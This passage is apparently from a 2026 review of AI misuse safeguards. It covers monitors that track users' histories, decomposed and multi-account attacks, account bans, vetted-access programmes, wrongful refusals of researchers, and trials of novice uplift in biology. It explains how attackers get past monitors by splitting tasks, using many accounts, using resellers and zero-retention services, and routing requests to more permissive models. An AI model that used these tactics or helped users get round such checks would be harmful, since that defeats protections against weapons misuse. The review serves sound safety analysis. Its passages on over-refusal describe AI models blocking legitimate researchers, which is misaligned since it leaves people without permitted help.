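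Next, they gave the detector access to each user's history. A simple version reads up to about 100 of the most recent prompts. It worked when half of an attacker's prompts were harmful, but an attacker can fill that window with innocent questions. The researchers therefore scored every prompt in a history of up to 400 and kept up to 30 of the most suspicious, regardless of age. A language model then judged the user from this selection. The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 with the retrained Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama-3-70B.

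An AUC of 0.86 means that, on average, 14 per cent of harmless users look more suspicious than a given attacker, or 140,000 people on a service with a million harmless users. Diluting the attack with innocent questions also raised the false-positive rate of every classifier in the study. The harmless prompts came from WMDP questions, which are close to weapons work, so most real users would be easier to distinguish from attackers. The result is more representative of biologists, the users a developer would least want to accuse falsely.

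### Sessions, agents and separate accounts

Isak and Dressman (2026) later studied what a monitor should remember. In *Magnet*, they gave nine models the parts of two harmful projects, a phishing kit and a petrol bomb, in three ways. An attack counted as successful if it obtained at least half of the components. Attacks succeeded in 18.7 per cent of runs when all the parts were in one prompt, 26 per cent when they were sent one at a time in a single conversation, and 37.4 per cent when each part was sent in a new conversation. An expert had split up the projects beforehand, so the experiment didn't test how well a novice could split them. Splitting made little difference with two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

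The proposed monitor records what users have obtained, not what they say they want. Experts list the components of each dangerous project, and the monitor keeps one bit per component for every user. In the sourdough example, the bits stand for fermentation, wet dough and steam, so a user who has asked about fermentation and steam has the record 1 0 1. A later conversation about wet dough changes it to 1 1 1. The monitor flags an account once its record contains a preset share of the components. Harmless conversations in between don't erase anything from the record. But the bits never reset, so a professional baker would eventually collect them all, and the monitor can't detect a project that no expert has listed.

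Attackers can also spread the work over many accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), an open-weight model divided hard cybersecurity exercises among several copies of GPT-5.2, giving each only a narrow, ordinary-looking engineering task. With this help, the open-weight model solved 37 to 40 per cent of the exercises, up from none on its own. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack split up within a single conversation, but only a fifth of those spread across accounts.

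Their own monitor scores how suspicious each new request is and groups it with similar requests from all users. It finds similar requests by comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. If a group collects enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the worst of them together and judges whether they belong to one attack. This caught attacks about 30 per cent earlier than standard monitoring and barely delayed 99 per cent of traffic. During two months of testing by attackers who knew how the monitor worked, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of them across accounts.

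But the traffic was simulated, with at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A real service has far more, and the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. Other monitors also have problems with timing. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), monitors that judged an agent's actions raised their first flag during the harmful part of a decomposed task in only 33 to 50 per cent of harmful cases. They also flagged requests the model had already refused.

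### From a flag to a ban

Nearly all the requests a monitor flags can be innocent, so it makes sense for a developer to respond in stages. It can add the monitor's score to the account's record, send a warning after several flags, and suspend the account while a person reads the conversations. A warning may put off someone who is just curious, but it also alerts a determined attacker. OpenAI chose another intermediate step, training GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests from flagged users. After the review, the developer can restore the account, ban it or report its owner to the authorities.

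In the later stages, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators examine suspicious activity, try to identify who is behind it, ban the accounts, use the findings to improve the classifiers and, when relevant, inform governments. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and human investigations. Outsiders can't easily check how consistently developers act on flags. *The Violation State* (2026) describes 30 sessions of repeated policy violations in ChatGPT with no sign of consequences for the account, but the test may have been too short for a slower system to react.

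Bans change the arithmetic of repeated tries. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of detection, the chance of making 100 attempts undetected is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent. Let p be the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards and d the chance that it leads to a ban. The chance of succeeding before or at the moment of the ban is then

p / (p + d − pd)

If each try has a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding and a 5 per cent chance of getting the user banned, the user has about a 2 per cent chance of ever succeeding, however many times they are willing to try. Without bans, a user who tried 1,000 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

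Banning people after one flag would be unfair, though. At the 0.05 per cent refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, an honest user who sends 2,000 requests has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. If the developer waits for five flags, the honest user's risk of a ban falls to 0.4 per cent, but the attacker's chance of success rises from 2 to 9 per cent. Both calculations treat flags as independent. In practice, false alarms would be concentrated among people such as biologists, and an attacker whose wording avoids detection once will probably avoid it again.

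Attackers can largely avoid this kind of ban through decomposition, which splits a task into requests that are each harmless. A check on single exchanges then flags them about as often as honest users, and only judging the whole history can raise d.

### The biology cases of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, spreading the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the work's purpose. The safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, before Anthropic banned its accounts.

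The report also covers five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. All involved people evading Anthropic's ban on use from certain regions, and the signs of trouble lay partly in what they asked and partly in how they had reached the service:

- A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application named a military research institute, which led Anthropic to investigate. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models.
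- A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals connected through rented American servers, with an automatically generated username at a privacy-focused email provider. The classifiers on stronger models confined this work to two weak ones, where Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical.
- An account with a random email address exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. Its logins led to proxies shared with a banned network of accounts. It turned out to be a reseller with more than a dozen customers, one of whom had Claude Opus 5 draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour.
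- Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. One told Claude to keep the identity of the agents vague in progress reports. Anthropic banned both for evading the regional restrictions.

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company blocked these scientists, but the classifiers stopped much less than that suggests. They allowed the orthopoxvirus application because it aimed to weaken the virus, and they largely allowed the work on venoms and toxins by design. In those cases, the bans ended access. Anthropic did not establish that the users intended harm. It calls them working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

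None of the five was a novice, so the cases are poor evidence of how well monitoring stops beginners. Anthropic argues that users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, which would make novices easier to catch. They would be harder to catch if they used software like the weak model in the 2025 benchmark to word their questions.

### When an account is not a person

Most of these monitors assume that each account belongs to a different person. In the earlier calculation, an attacker had a 2 per cent chance of success per account, so an attacker with 35 accounts would have an even chance of succeeding. New accounts are evidently not hard to get. The operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days of the ban, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. The 2026 monitor links accounts that make similar requests, but this helps only while all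 the accounts are with the same developer.

No developer has a complete record if someone uses several services. Even before the ban, the same platform sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude would have refused them, and the platform's developer later modified it to send biology questions to other, more permissive models. Anthropic shared its findings with the affected model developers, but only after an investigation. If an attacker runs a weak model on their own computer, no one else has a record of what they ask.

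Resellers create the opposite problem, because they combine many people's questions in one account. A monitor could mistake innocent requests from a dozen strangers for one person's harmful plan, or miss a real plan among them.

Some business customers also have zero-retention agreements, under which the developer does not store their conversations. These agreements protect trade secrets and patient records but leave no history to examine, and the chikungunya platform used such a service to hide its content. Keeping histories reduces the privacy of innocent users, since a monitor that compares accounts has to process their conversations too. A record like Magnet's could reveal less than full transcripts, though a human reviewer would still need to read some of the text before banning anyone.

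Even a complete history may not show what someone intends. In a 30-day review of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Someone developing a vaccine and someone planning a weapon may ask the same questions in the same order for months. Anthropic concludes that in such fields it needs evidence about who the user is and where they work.

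## Restricting who may use which capabilities

A user's questions may never reveal whether they have a legitimate reason for asking, but a professional can show a trade licence. Under trusted access, a developer asks for such evidence and gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from the public. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in 2026 with their strongest models for biology and cybersecurity. Google DeepMind also has a trusted access programme, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*.

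### From application to logbook

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes the checks for one trusted-access programme. Applicants must prove who they are, which organisation they belong to and that they may apply on its behalf. They must also describe their research, which has to fit the organisation's mission. This makes lying harder because, for example, a vaccine project would look suspicious if the applicant worked for an accounting firm.

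The organisation then accepts a contract that limits it to the research it described. It confirms that it has channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls against rogue employees, and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and it must cover the cost of any claims against OpenAI that result from misuse of its credentials. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its discretion, without a refund. These terms give the institution good reasons to watch its own staff, although they don't block dangerous requests.

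A developer can give approved users different levels of access. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for biologists. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. The Research tier is for frontier biology, includes a newer model and requires a further review. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly, presumably because it has checked them less.

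An organisation's approval doesn't automatically cover all its employees. In larger organisations, an administrator turns the model on for approved employees, and a mistake at this step can give unapproved employees access. An employee with two roles in the system can use the model if one role allows it, even if the other forbids it.

After admitting customers to Mythos, its most restricted models, Anthropic by default stores their conversations for 30 days so that it can monitor them, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Eligible security customers that already have a zero-retention agreement can keep it for now, so some customers can use Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model without Anthropic storing their conversations. The company is introducing a system that keeps the conversations on the customer's own servers and checks them there automatically. *Made with Fable 5.1* notes that the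 customer would by default do any human review itself, which means an organisation would have to investigate its own people.

### One request from three users

Suppose three people ask Anthropic's service for help testing whether an intruder could break into the software that controls a laboratory's freezers. The first has an ordinary, unverified account. The second is a biologist in Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, and the third works for a security firm in its Cyber Verification Program.

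The first user's request goes to Claude Fable, the public model. Fable's classifiers detect a penetration test, an attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. They pass the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, as described in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The biologist can use Mythos with looser safeguards only for the life sciences, so the cybersecurity safeguards still apply. The security firm gets its answer from Mythos.

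If all three instead ask for help planning a virology experiment, the biologist gets the answer from Mythos and the security firm should not.

| User | Testing the freezer software | Planning a virology experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers |
| Verified biologist | Cybersecurity safeguards apply | Mythos answers |
| Vetted security firm | Mythos answers | Biology safeguards apply |

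Separate approvals make sense because an expert in one of these fields is usually a novice in the other.

### One model under two names

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic introduced them in June 2026 and kept this arrangement in versions 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November. Unlike a model with parts that can be switched on or off, Fable stores the restricted knowledge in the same weights it uses to answer the public, so anyone who gets a request past its classifiers gets Mythos's capabilities for that request.

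Vetting determines for whom the developer relaxes the other safeguards, so it doesn't stop anyone by itself. It contributes to safety indirectly, because a developer can apply much stricter classifiers to the public if vetted professionals can still get access. Fable's classifiers block most biology research, which would be hard to justify if no biologist could get an exemption.

The Opus models that answer redirected requests are capable too. Opus 5, which handles the biology requests, drafted the orthopoxvirus grant application for a reseller's customer. The newest Opus model, Opus 5.5, comes close to Mythos in raw ability. With its safeguards off, it scored 82.6 per cent on Anthropic's own protein design test, compared with 85.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic seems to have recognised the risk in cybersecurity, where users now need verification for the advanced functions of Opus 5.5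 and Sonnet 5.5 too.

### OpenAI's two tiers for security work

OpenAI's programme for security professionals is called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a Blue tier, which gives approved defenders general-purpose models with fewer safeguards, and a Red tier, which gives them models specially trained for cybersecurity. OpenAI measured how often its models answered requests about advanced attack techniques:

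| Access | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refused nearly every request in this test. Refusal training was evidently enough to block these requests when users made them directly. Blue users are vetted instead of facing the classifiers, and the test doesn't measure what happens when one of them tries a jailbreak. For Daybreak Red, OpenAI trained a separate model to refuse less.

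OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a small group of testers would get GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions first, followed by Daybreak Blue customers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to name the first organisations. Everyone else gets a version that relies partly on refusal training. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests on the company's own collection of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one jailbreak in twelve for the classifiers and monitors to catch.

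### Releasing in stages

Both companies widened access in steps. Anthropic gave selected partners a preview of Mythos, then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. It had said broader access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

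Releasing a model to a small group first limits the damage if something goes wrong, and gives defenders time to fix flaws before everyone has a tool that finds them. It tests the safeguards less well than a wide release would, because vetted partners have little reason to attack them. Delay also annoys customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Astra's staggered release frustrated users and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised.

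The developer of a closed-weight model can also withdraw it after release. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within days of launching them, after the US government intervened. But the developer can't take back answers people have already received.

### What triggers a restriction

Developers tie their strictest safeguards to capability thresholds, which they define in advance. OpenAI's upper two are High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

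- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model at this level. It treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI said at GPT-5's launch that it had no definitive evidence the model could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm.

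Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, for help with known weapons, and CB-2, for help with novel ones. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 with automated tests, attacks by experts and an exercise that paired biologists with AI specialists. It concluded that the model was more capable than Mythos 5 but short of the next tier, and kept the same restrictions on research biology. In cybersecurity, it placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower risk category of its own framework, although the model was the strongest it had released. OpenAI's top rating for Astra and Anthropic's lower one for Mythos 5.1 are based on different definitions, so they don't show which model is more dangerous.

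Companies make these judgements about their own products, with limited outside checks. The non-profit group SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but needs the company's approval to publish. METR, another non-profit evaluator, has access similar to an employee's. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's findings but can't veto them. Biological risks are also harder to check than cybersecurity risks. Guerra, of RAND, told the Financial Times (republished in The Irish Times) that no one can test the whole process, because that would mean having someone build a weapon.

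All these reviews concern the models and the companies' risk assessments. To test the vetting, an outsider would have to submit false applications and count how many succeed. Neither company reports such a test in describing its programmes, or gives the share of applicants it rejects.

### Researchers wrongly blocked

Strict safeguards can also hinder people who protect the public. Digital Trends, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. The article doesn't specify which model they used or whether the problem delayed their work.

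Others seem to have had trouble similar to the CDC's. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security professionals also met high refusal rates across the leading models. Such refusals can drive customers away. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

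The companies have responded by making their classifiers more precise. Anthropic expected about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding tool with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. It then recorded about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks across three products with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. If the two figures are comparable, the rate has fallen to about 16 per cent of what it was in June. Part of the first reduction came from a rule change that lets the public use Fable to look for software flaws, though not to write attacks that exploit them. These percentages also don't show how many honest users the safeguards still block, which would require absolute numbers.

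More precise safeguards have helped researchers less in biology. Anthropic reduced interventions by 85 per cent for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, but research questions still go to an Opus model. Researchers like those at the CDC would need trusted access instead. Public health agencies would have to enrol in advance, because an outbreak may not leave time to apply.

### Who gets in

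Vetting tends to favour large institutions, which have lawyers to read the contract and staff to oversee access. OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind to enterprise customers in the United States, and it names the drug companies Amgen and Moderna among its partners. Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of organisations in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists three principles for admission: research with a clear public benefit, good governance, and secure control over who uses the model. A small laboratory may do equally valuable research but find it harder to document its governance and access controls.

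The companies have since widened access. OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026. The following month it announced free access for vetted academic laboratories, with up to 30 seats each for up to a year, as *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026) reports. This offer covers only laboratories at US universities. Daybreak also accepts individuals, but a biologist without an institution still has no obvious way to get access to GPT-Rosalind.

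A developer can also vet the task instead of the person. Anthropic's business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans software for flaws and tracks repairs, even if they haven't joined the Cyber Verification Program. They can't ask the model for whatever they like. This works for a well-defined job such as checking code, but it would be harder to arrange for open-ended research.

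### Stolen logins and insiders

An unauthorised person could gain access through any approved account. If 100 laboratories each have 30 accounts, and each account has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of being used by such a person, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one account will be used this way within the year.

OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys since September 2026. A hardware key is a small physical device that proves the account holder's identity, so a thief with only the password can't log in. It doesn't stop an account holder from willingly sharing access. OpenAI forbids users to share GPT-Rosalind credentials or use their own products to pass its capabilities to outsiders, but a user who breaks that rule looks legitimate at login. Monitoring might reveal that several people's questions are coming from one account, provided that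 the developer keeps the history.

Insiders are harder to stop because their credentials are real. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that drug companies already have protocols for handling dangerous biological material and that AI developers can "piggyback on those protocols". This is reasonable, but such protocols mainly control access to laboratory samples, and an employee may be able to use a language model from home. A better reason to worry less about insiders is that those with training gain less from the model than a novice would. This doesn't apply to untrained employees, such as an accountant at a drug company, so approval for each user matters as well as approval for the organisation.

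### What the law requires

Neither US federal law nor the EU's AI Act requires identity checks or tiers of access for language models. The EU's act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but largely lets them choose how.

The US government has decided who could use particular models. In *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reports that in June the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to take both offline. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. An executive order that month set up a framework for examining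 the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but developers don't have to take part.

OpenAI objected that government approval of customers should not become the long-term default. Export restrictions are also a poor substitute for vetting users, because they exclude foreign vaccine researchers and allow domestic novices.

### Why vetting suits novices

Vetting tests for the things a novice lacks, such as a professional record and an employer willing to vouch for them. Suppose that one applicant in 100,000 wants to cause harm, and that the programme admits 90 per cent of honest professionals. If the malicious applicants are novices and only 1 per cent of them manage to fake an affiliation, the odds that an admitted user is malicious are

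(1 / 100,000) × (0.01 / 0.9) = 1 / 9,000,000

The check reduces the risk from novices 90-fold. But if the malicious applicants are genuine professionals, the programme admits 90 per cent of them too, and the odds remain at 1 in 100,000.

But novices can use the public version without applying and try to get past its safeguards, as the people who have worried OpenAI so far seem to have done. According to Digital Trends, hundreds of ChatGPT users began asking about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025. Experts who later examined some of the conversations judged part of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved, but a vetting programme for biologists would not have prevented these exchanges.

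Vetting users is ineffective for an open-weight model, because anyone who passes an identity check could post the weights publicly. It also achieves little if a competitor offers an equally capable model without vetting.

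## What novices gain from language models in trials

A safeguard can only remove help that a model would otherwise give. To measure that help, several research groups have assigned biology tasks to untrained people, let some of them use language models, and limited the rest to the internet.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial in a physical laboratory ran from June to August 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

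Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave a goal for each task but no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try as often as they liked.

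The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, and they ran without safety classifiers. They still had refusal training, but the tasks were harmless and probably triggered few refusals.

The main measure was completion of the three middle tasks. Four people with language models (5.2 per cent) and five without them (6.6 per cent) completed all three. The models seem to have helped most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with them and 55.3 per cent without. If the models made no difference, a gap that large in their favour would still occur about 6 per cent of the time. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on this task. Across the four tasks after the first, the group with models was ahead at all 22 steps the researchers tracked except finishing the cloning.

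### What nine successes can show

There were only nine successes, so different outcomes for two or three people could have reversed the main result. The group with models succeeded 0.79 times as often as the other group, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with any effect from cutting a novice's chances by three quarters to multiplying them by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 per cent without a model and 40.4 per cent with one. At the rates they saw, the trial would probably have missed a near doubling of the success rate, from 6.6 to 12.3 per cent. It had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an increase of that size, which is equivalent to doubling the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

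The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at 85.5 per cent. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

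The trial is more useful for setting an upper limit on how much models help novices. Both intervals end at 2.62, and if models had helped that much, about 17 per cent of novices would have completed the three middle tasks. It is therefore unlikely that mid-2025 models, used the way these participants used them, produce a large average gain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because both the models and people's skill at using them are improving.

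### When the advice was wrong

One explanation for the small gain is that laboratory work depends on skills that people can't learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation because videos let people watch how a technique is done.

But the models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said they often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks to see how much this mattered. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on the cloning task.

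Of the 60 people with language models who ordered materials for cloning, 12 finished. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method, so only 29 could have succeeded at the bench. The success rate among those 29 was 41 per cent. The original analysis implied a rate of 21 per cent, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. That rate was based on the 56 people who had ordered the right pieces, but many of them had also ordered other pieces.

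Choosing the pieces is done on a computer and requires no manual skill. If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. These counts also cover only the group with language models, so they are better evidence of why its members failed than of why it did no better than the other group.

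Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, and they conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. However, newer models still make other mistakes in cloning. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test published in October, GPT-6 Astra did best but passed only 27.0 per cent of the tasks that required a cloning protocol. Even with ten attempts at each, it left 14 of the 50 unsolved. The failures were mostly near misses, with errors that an experienced molecular biologist would routinely catch but a novice probably wouldn't. Few came from missing basic knowledge.

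There seems to be no published laboratory trial with 2026 models yet, so it is unknown how much these improvements help a novice with lab work.

### Written tests

Novices gained much more when the task was to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people without biological expertise on eight sets of tasks, which ranged from multiple-choice questions to programming a laboratory robot. Ten participants came from fields such as English and film, and switched between working with and without language models. The other 47 had a technical background, and most did a single task, either with or without language models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

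The headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times.

One of the eight sets came from the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's collection of 322 questions about why a virology experiment went wrong and how to fix it. Test-takers must pick out every correct statement from a list, so random guessing rarely succeeds. Novices got 5.1 per cent right with the internet and 27.7 per cent with language models, while expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent. By May 2026, the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent without human help, according to Hindustan Times.

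The comparison with experts favours the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question and the help of a language model, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes and no model. The novices still didn't get as much out of the models as they could have. On a test of molecular biology, they scored 25.3 per cent with a model's help, while models working alone scored 49.2 per cent. The novices also overestimated their accuracy. When they were completely confident in an answer they had reached with a model, it was right only about 45 per cent of the time.

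On one task, designing a virus on paper in several steps, language models gave no advantage. Participants scored 58.2 per cent without them and 53.4 per cent with them. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that describes the method, and they suspect this made a model unnecessary. The result supports O'Brien and colleagues' point that a model adds little for someone who already has the text. However, only about 15 people did the task, and all had technical backgrounds that may have helped them follow the paper.

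### What the 89.6 per cent counts

The models in this study had their safeguards on. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 per cent of participants with models had little difficulty getting past the safeguards, and conclude that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in realistic situations.

The evidence for that is thin. After each task, participants wrote a few lines about how it had gone, and the suggested questions didn't mention safeguards. A language model searched these notes for complaints about refusals or safety filters, and found none in 89.6 per cent of cases. A participant who met a refusal might have switched to another model and forgotten to mention it. The percentages in this part of the study also fit a total of 77, although only 57 people took part, so some people were apparently counted more than once.

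When the researchers gave the virus design task directly to four models, two refused most or all of the requests. But participants could choose among models from several companies, so a refusal from one was not much of an obstacle. Most of the questions were also ordinary science that a well-designed safeguard should allow. The figure is reasonable evidence that refusals seldom hindered this kind of work, but it doesn't measure how the same safeguards would affect someone openly trying to make a weapon.

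### Why the results differ

A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, falls between the other two studies. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a three-day task. Five could use only the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. One person in the internet-only group and three in the o1 group finished on the first attempt. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped people who got stuck, which makes the result harder to interpret.

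| Study | Task | Success with internet alone | Success with language models | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Three laboratory tasks over eight weeks | 6.6% | 5.2% | Classifiers off |
| Zhang and colleagues | Questions and programming, up to 13 hours | About 5% | Just over 17% | On |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | One three-day laboratory task, first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Not stated |

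The kind of task explains the pattern better than the age of the models does, since the first two studies used largely the same generation and the pilot used an older model. A written task requires only a correct answer, but in the laboratory novices also have to apply that answer using unfamiliar equipment. In an early version of the pilot, ChatGPT's instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the volunteers' machines didn't have.

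A wrong answer also does more damage in a long project than on a test, where it affects only one question. In the laboratory trial, one wrong choice of DNA could ruin all the work that followed.

The benefit of a model also depends on how much time people are given, because those without one can see that something has failed in the laboratory, try again and catch up. In the pilot, the gap shrank from two people to one after a second attempt, when three people in the internet group and four in the model group had finished. A final chemical test confirmed the protein for two of the three and three of the four. Speed was also the clearest benefit in the cell-growing task. A model that mainly saves time could still matter for misuse, because novices in Clymer and colleagues' risk model fail largely by running out of the time they are willing to spend.

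### How long hands-on skill will remain a barrier

Hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many experts assumed. Hong and colleagues expected that growing cells would be hard without a teacher, because it depends on cleanliness and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. But more than half of the group without language models taught themselves to do it from the internet.

Machines can also replace some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA correctly in all three experiments. The model's first scripts contained errors, but it fixed them after seeing the error messages. The researchers ran the experiments themselves, so the results don't show that a novice could do the same. A novice of modest means would also need access to such a robot.

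A model could also watch people work and correct them. OhmyNews' *천재의 시대는 끝나고 AI 장비의 시대가 온다* (2026) describes smart glasses that film an experiment and warn the wearer before a mistake. According to the article, complete beginners wearing them produced data within a week that one of the system's developers couldn't tell apart from that of a researcher with ten years' experience. This is a second-hand account of a developer's claim about his own product, and a controlled trial could easily find a smaller effect. If the claim holds up, it would undermine the strongest reason to think that text alone gives novices little help.

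All of these results concern biology. In cybersecurity, a model's output can be a working program, which leaves the user less to do after getting an answer, so the low uplift in the laboratory trial is no reason to expect low uplift there. The experiment by Brown and colleagues, in which GPT-5.2 helped an open-weight model with cybersecurity exercises, measured how much one model gains from another, and a person might gain more or less.

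### Guarded and unguarded models

None of the three studies measured what a safeguard prevents, because each compared language models with the internet. To measure this, researchers would have to randomly assign novices to the same model with or without the safeguard. The difference in performance between the groups would be the uplift that the safeguard removed.

Such a trial would have to be large. If 12.3 per cent of people succeeded with the unguarded model and 6.6 per cent with the guarded one, researchers would need, by a standard calculation, about 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is five times as many in each group as in the laboratory trial. Easier tasks would require fewer people but would be less like the projects that developers worry about.

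The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab might be able to afford it. The lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. One of its two aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

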